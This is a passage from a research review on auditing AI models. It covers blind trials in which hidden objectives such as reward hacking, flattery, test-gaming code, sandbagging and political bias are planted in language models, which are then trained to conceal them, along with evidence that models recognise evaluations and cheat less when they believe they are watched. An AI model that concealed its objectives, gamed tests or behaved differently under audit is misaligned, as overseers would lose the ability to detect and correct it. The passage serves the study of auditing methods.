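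However, a lower distance does not reliably mean a better policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains a policy on it and revises the code. On ten manipulation tasks, the rewards had EPIC distances of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the reference reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Five rounds of revision significantly reduced the distance in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and increased it in 10. The correlation between distance and the rank of the policy's benchmark score was −0.08 on these tasks and 0.08 on four others.

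This has at least two possible explanations. First, the policies had a limited training budget, so their scores also depended on how easy each reward was to learn from, and EPIC is designed to ignore the shaping that makes learning easier. Second, the transitions came from a competent policy, which rarely visits the states where a spurious reward would differ from the reference.

Chatbot reward models have received less attention. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists EPIC, DARD and STARC among the ways to evaluate them, but Nyanhongo and colleagues leave language models to future work. The calculation could be simple. If a model gives one score to each complete answer, VAL subtracts from that score the average score of a fixed chatbot's answers to the same prompt. The auditor could do this for both rewards and correlate the results, but there is no trusted reference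 reward for answers.

Even with a reference, a distance is a single number, and different faults can produce the same one. Suppose a second reward model for the cup task gives the correct reward, plus 0.29 whenever the sun is shining. If it is sunny half the time, regardless of the cup, this model's EPIC distance from the correct reward is 0.14, the same as for the lamp reward on ordinary recordings. But the robot can't change the weather, so the optimal policy still delivers the cup. Because the effect of the weather is the same for every action, VAL would remove it, and the STARC distance would be 0.

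To learn that the lamp is the problem, the auditor has to look at the individual transitions where the two canonical rewards differ most. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of these, each showing either a lit lamp with no cup on the tray or a cup on the tray with the lamp off.

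## Blind trials: do auditors find an objective that was planted?

If an auditor reports that a robot's reward model scores the robot on whether a lamp is lit instead of whether a cup is delivered, usually nobody can check whether the auditor is right. To measure how often an auditing method is right, researchers need models with known faults, and the most direct way to get them is to plant the faults. In a blind trial, researchers train a fault into a model, keep it secret from the auditors, and see whether they find it.

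### Detection and false alarms

The detection rate $d$ is the share of faulty models that the auditor flags. The false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of sound models that the auditor flags:

$$d = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{fault}), \qquad f = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{no fault}).$$

An auditor who flags models at random has $d = f$, so a method is useful only if $d > f$. In this notation, Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about attribution methods is that $d \le f$ in the worst case.

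How far to trust a flag also depends on how common faults are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 models have a spurious objective, and that a method detects 80% of the faulty models but also flags 10% of the sound ones. It flags 40 of the 50 faulty models and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so only 40 of the 135 flagged models (30%) have the fault. Of the 865 models it clears, 10 (1.2%) are faulty, down from 5% before the audit. A flag from this method is therefore a good reason to investigate a model further before deciding whether to reject it.

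The detection and false-alarm rates both depend on whether the auditor is asked to confirm a suspicion, such as that a policy uses the brake light, or to name an unsuspected feature without any hint. As with searches for biases in reward models, testing more candidates raises both rates.

Few trials measure false alarms. The user study by Adebayo and colleagues, who planted signals in image classifiers, is an exception because participants also rated a sound classifier. Among participants given concept activation, a warning about spurious signals lowered the median ratings of both the spurious model and the sound one by a point. The warning seems to have made people stricter without helping them tell the models apart. Warned participants who had no explanation rated the spurious model higher than the sound one, with medians of 4 and 3. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, but in a trial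 with only faulty models, the warning would have looked like an improvement.

### Human teams

The best-known blind trial on a language model is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They gave a model the objective of reward hacking (exploiting a reward model's errors to get high scores) and trained it to conceal that objective. Three of the four blinded teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

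Three of the four teams found the planted objective, which is encouraging because they had to find it and not just confirm it. But with so few teams, the 95% interval for the true detection rate runs from 19% to 99%. The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because the teams weren't given any models without a planted objective.

In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published less encouraging results from an auditing game that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the game as a case where access to models' outputs alone was not enough to identify the ones that were sandbagging.

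### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Once people learn which objective was planted, they can't repeat the trial, so comparing methods with human teams is slow. *AuditBench* instead uses a language-model agent as the auditor and gives it many models to investigate.

Sheshadri and colleagues made copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each. One copy always flatters the user. Another, when given an impossible programming problem, writes code that only produces the answers needed to pass the tests and presents it as a complete solution. Others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, or slip exploitable flaws into the reward functions they write.

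The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the resulting models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to. The milder version of this training had the models imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The stronger version, which uses a method called KTO, also treated the models' earlier admissions as examples to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models. After this training, every model still showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

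The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model under investigation, and usually use one extra tool, until it had written 25,000 tokens. It then listed ten guesses, and a second language model checked whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

Three of the tools change how the auditor gets text out of the model. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without a chat format. In the scaffolded versions, an auxiliary language model writes a varied set of prompts, and the tool returns all the results at once. Petri is a separate program that holds long test conversations with the model and summarizes them for the auditor. Honesty steering changes the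 model's activations by adding a direction associated with honest answers.

| Tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

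The scoring behind these detection rates is generous, because nine wrong guesses aren't penalized if the tenth is right. An auditor could match some of the 14 behaviours without any investigation by listing common worries about chatbots, such as flattery and excessive agreement. Running the same auditor on the original Llama would give a false-alarm rate, but only a rough one, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had, so a guess counted as wrong might describe a real fault.

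The large number of runs makes the averages look more precise than they are. Repeating a run reduces the noise from the auditor's choices, but there are only 14 behaviours, and a different set could change the ranking of the tools. Haiku 4.5 is also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a current auditor might find more.

### How much depends on the planting

The auditor's success rate differed greatly between the two ways of planting behaviours. With scaffolded text completion, the auditor found 86.6% of the behaviours planted through documents when the model had the milder concealment training, and 82.6% when it had the stronger kind. The overall average was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations.

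Across all the tools, the auditor succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on the easiest group (documents, milder concealment) and 22.2% on the hardest (conversations, stronger concealment). In the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

The five tools that use the model's internals followed the same pattern. They included sparse autoencoders, honesty steering and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations. On the easiest group, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference to success on models trained on conversations with the milder concealment, and after the stronger concealment training they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

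Whether the auditor found a particular behaviour could still depend heavily on the tool it used. One group of models voiced scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With ordinary chat, the auditor identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs on the easiest version. Sparse autoencoder features about regulation and criticism of government raised the count to 8, and activation oracles raised it to 14. Scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion reached 15 without access to the models' internals.

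Petri's summaries made some behaviours easier to detect and others harder. They raised detection of excessive deference to users from 17 of 64 runs to 41, but lowered detection of a bias about animal welfare from 60 to 37. An auditor could reasonably use both Petri and ordinary chat, as long as one doesn't replace the other.

### Evidence that doesn't lead to the answer

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

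The first is that the auditor often neglects a tool it has been given. In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the auditor never used it. When it used prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway, which reveals little. Scaffolding helps mainly by doing this work for the auditor.

Tools can also distract auditors. Auditors that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with ordinary chat, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

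Finally, the auditor may not work out what the evidence means. On the model that cheats at impossible programming problems, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming. The auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. It also misread a plain description of a model that grows more enthusiastic during a conversation, and reported sycophancy.

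Many of the results on single methods describe the evidence an auditor receives. Tian and colleagues, for example, measured how often a feature responds to text it should respond to, and similar studies measure the quality of a probe or a map. The detection rate also depends on whether the auditor asks for that evidence, believes it and draws the right conclusion from it.

### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

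There is good evidence that auditors find a planted objective when researchers plant only a correlation and the objective then develops through training, as in CoinRun. Unintended spurious objectives arise in the same way.

The shortcuts that image models learn on their own also look much like the planted ones. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) used an image generator to change one visual feature at a time and a vision-language model to judge whether that feature was relevant to the task. Fully fine-tuned convolutional networks tended to rely on local cues, such as traits that often occur together, while weakly supervised transformers relied more on the surroundings. A hospital tag is a local cue, and a blurred background changes the surroundings.

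Planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones in one respect. The *AuditBench* models were specially trained not to reveal their faults, whereas a robot policy that follows the colour of the background has had no such training.

The case against is stronger for *AuditBench*, where the researchers trained in the behaviour directly. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, citing earlier work, that such narrow training changes a small and fairly interpretable part of a model's representations. Some of the most successful tools may have been detecting traces of that training instead of the fault. Text completion, which asks a model to continue raw text, worked best on the models that had learned their behaviour from raw text. User sampling makes a model write a user's message. It exposed a model that gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, because the model reproduced its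 training conversations by inventing users who said they were from Anthropic. A preference that a reward model learned from thousands of ordinary comparisons would probably leave no such concentrated trace.

Blind trials also have a selection effect, because researchers can plant only faults they can describe, and those are the faults an auditor is most likely to guess. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that a reward model favoured triple spaces between words, which would not have been an obvious fault to plant or look for.

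The rates for document-trained models probably overstate how often auditors would find natural faults in language models. The 22% for the hardest group may be closer, but nobody knows which planting method produces faults most like natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues sensibly conclude that developers should test auditing tools on models trained in many different ways.

### Models that recognise a test

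Capable language models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. If they do, an audit measures their behaviour under test rather than their usual behaviour, and a detection rate measured on models that are worse at recognising tests will be too high for them.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This need not change what a model does. Anthropic's own audits used a stricter measure, which counts a transcript only if the model's internals connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 met that standard in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the size and direction of the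 effect on behaviour are both unclear from Anthropic's published results.

One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The post describes the work as very tentative, and telling a model about a test is not the same as the model noticing one.

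Developers already base safety claims on audits with this weakness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the report for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They based this fairly light review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

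Their doubt is about the detection rate. In the earlier illustration, if the method detected 22% of faulty models instead of 80%, it would miss 39 of the 50. Of the 894 models it cleared, 4.4% would be faulty, compared with 5% of all models before the audit.

### Robot policies and rewards learned from video

None of these detection rates comes from a robot policy or a reward learned from video. Comparable blind trials may exist for them, but the closest robot experiments were not blind. Hwang and colleagues knew which colours they had swapped when they tested their reward models. Liu and colleagues showed that GroundFscore correlates with failures in targeted trials, but they had chosen those failures themselves. Both results are about confirming a suspected fault, so they don't show how often an auditor would find one without already suspecting it.

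A blind trial on robot policies would need some policies trained on data with a planted correlation, such as a cloth colour that always accompanies one task, and some trained on data without it. The researchers would check whether each policy relies on the correlation before giving it to the auditors, because a planted correlation, like Xie and Alanwar's coloured square, doesn't always become a shortcut. The auditors would then name the feature each policy depends on, or report that they found none.

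Such a trial would also need a fair number of sound policies. If auditors examined 20 and raised no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). With no false alarms among 100, that limit falls to 3%.
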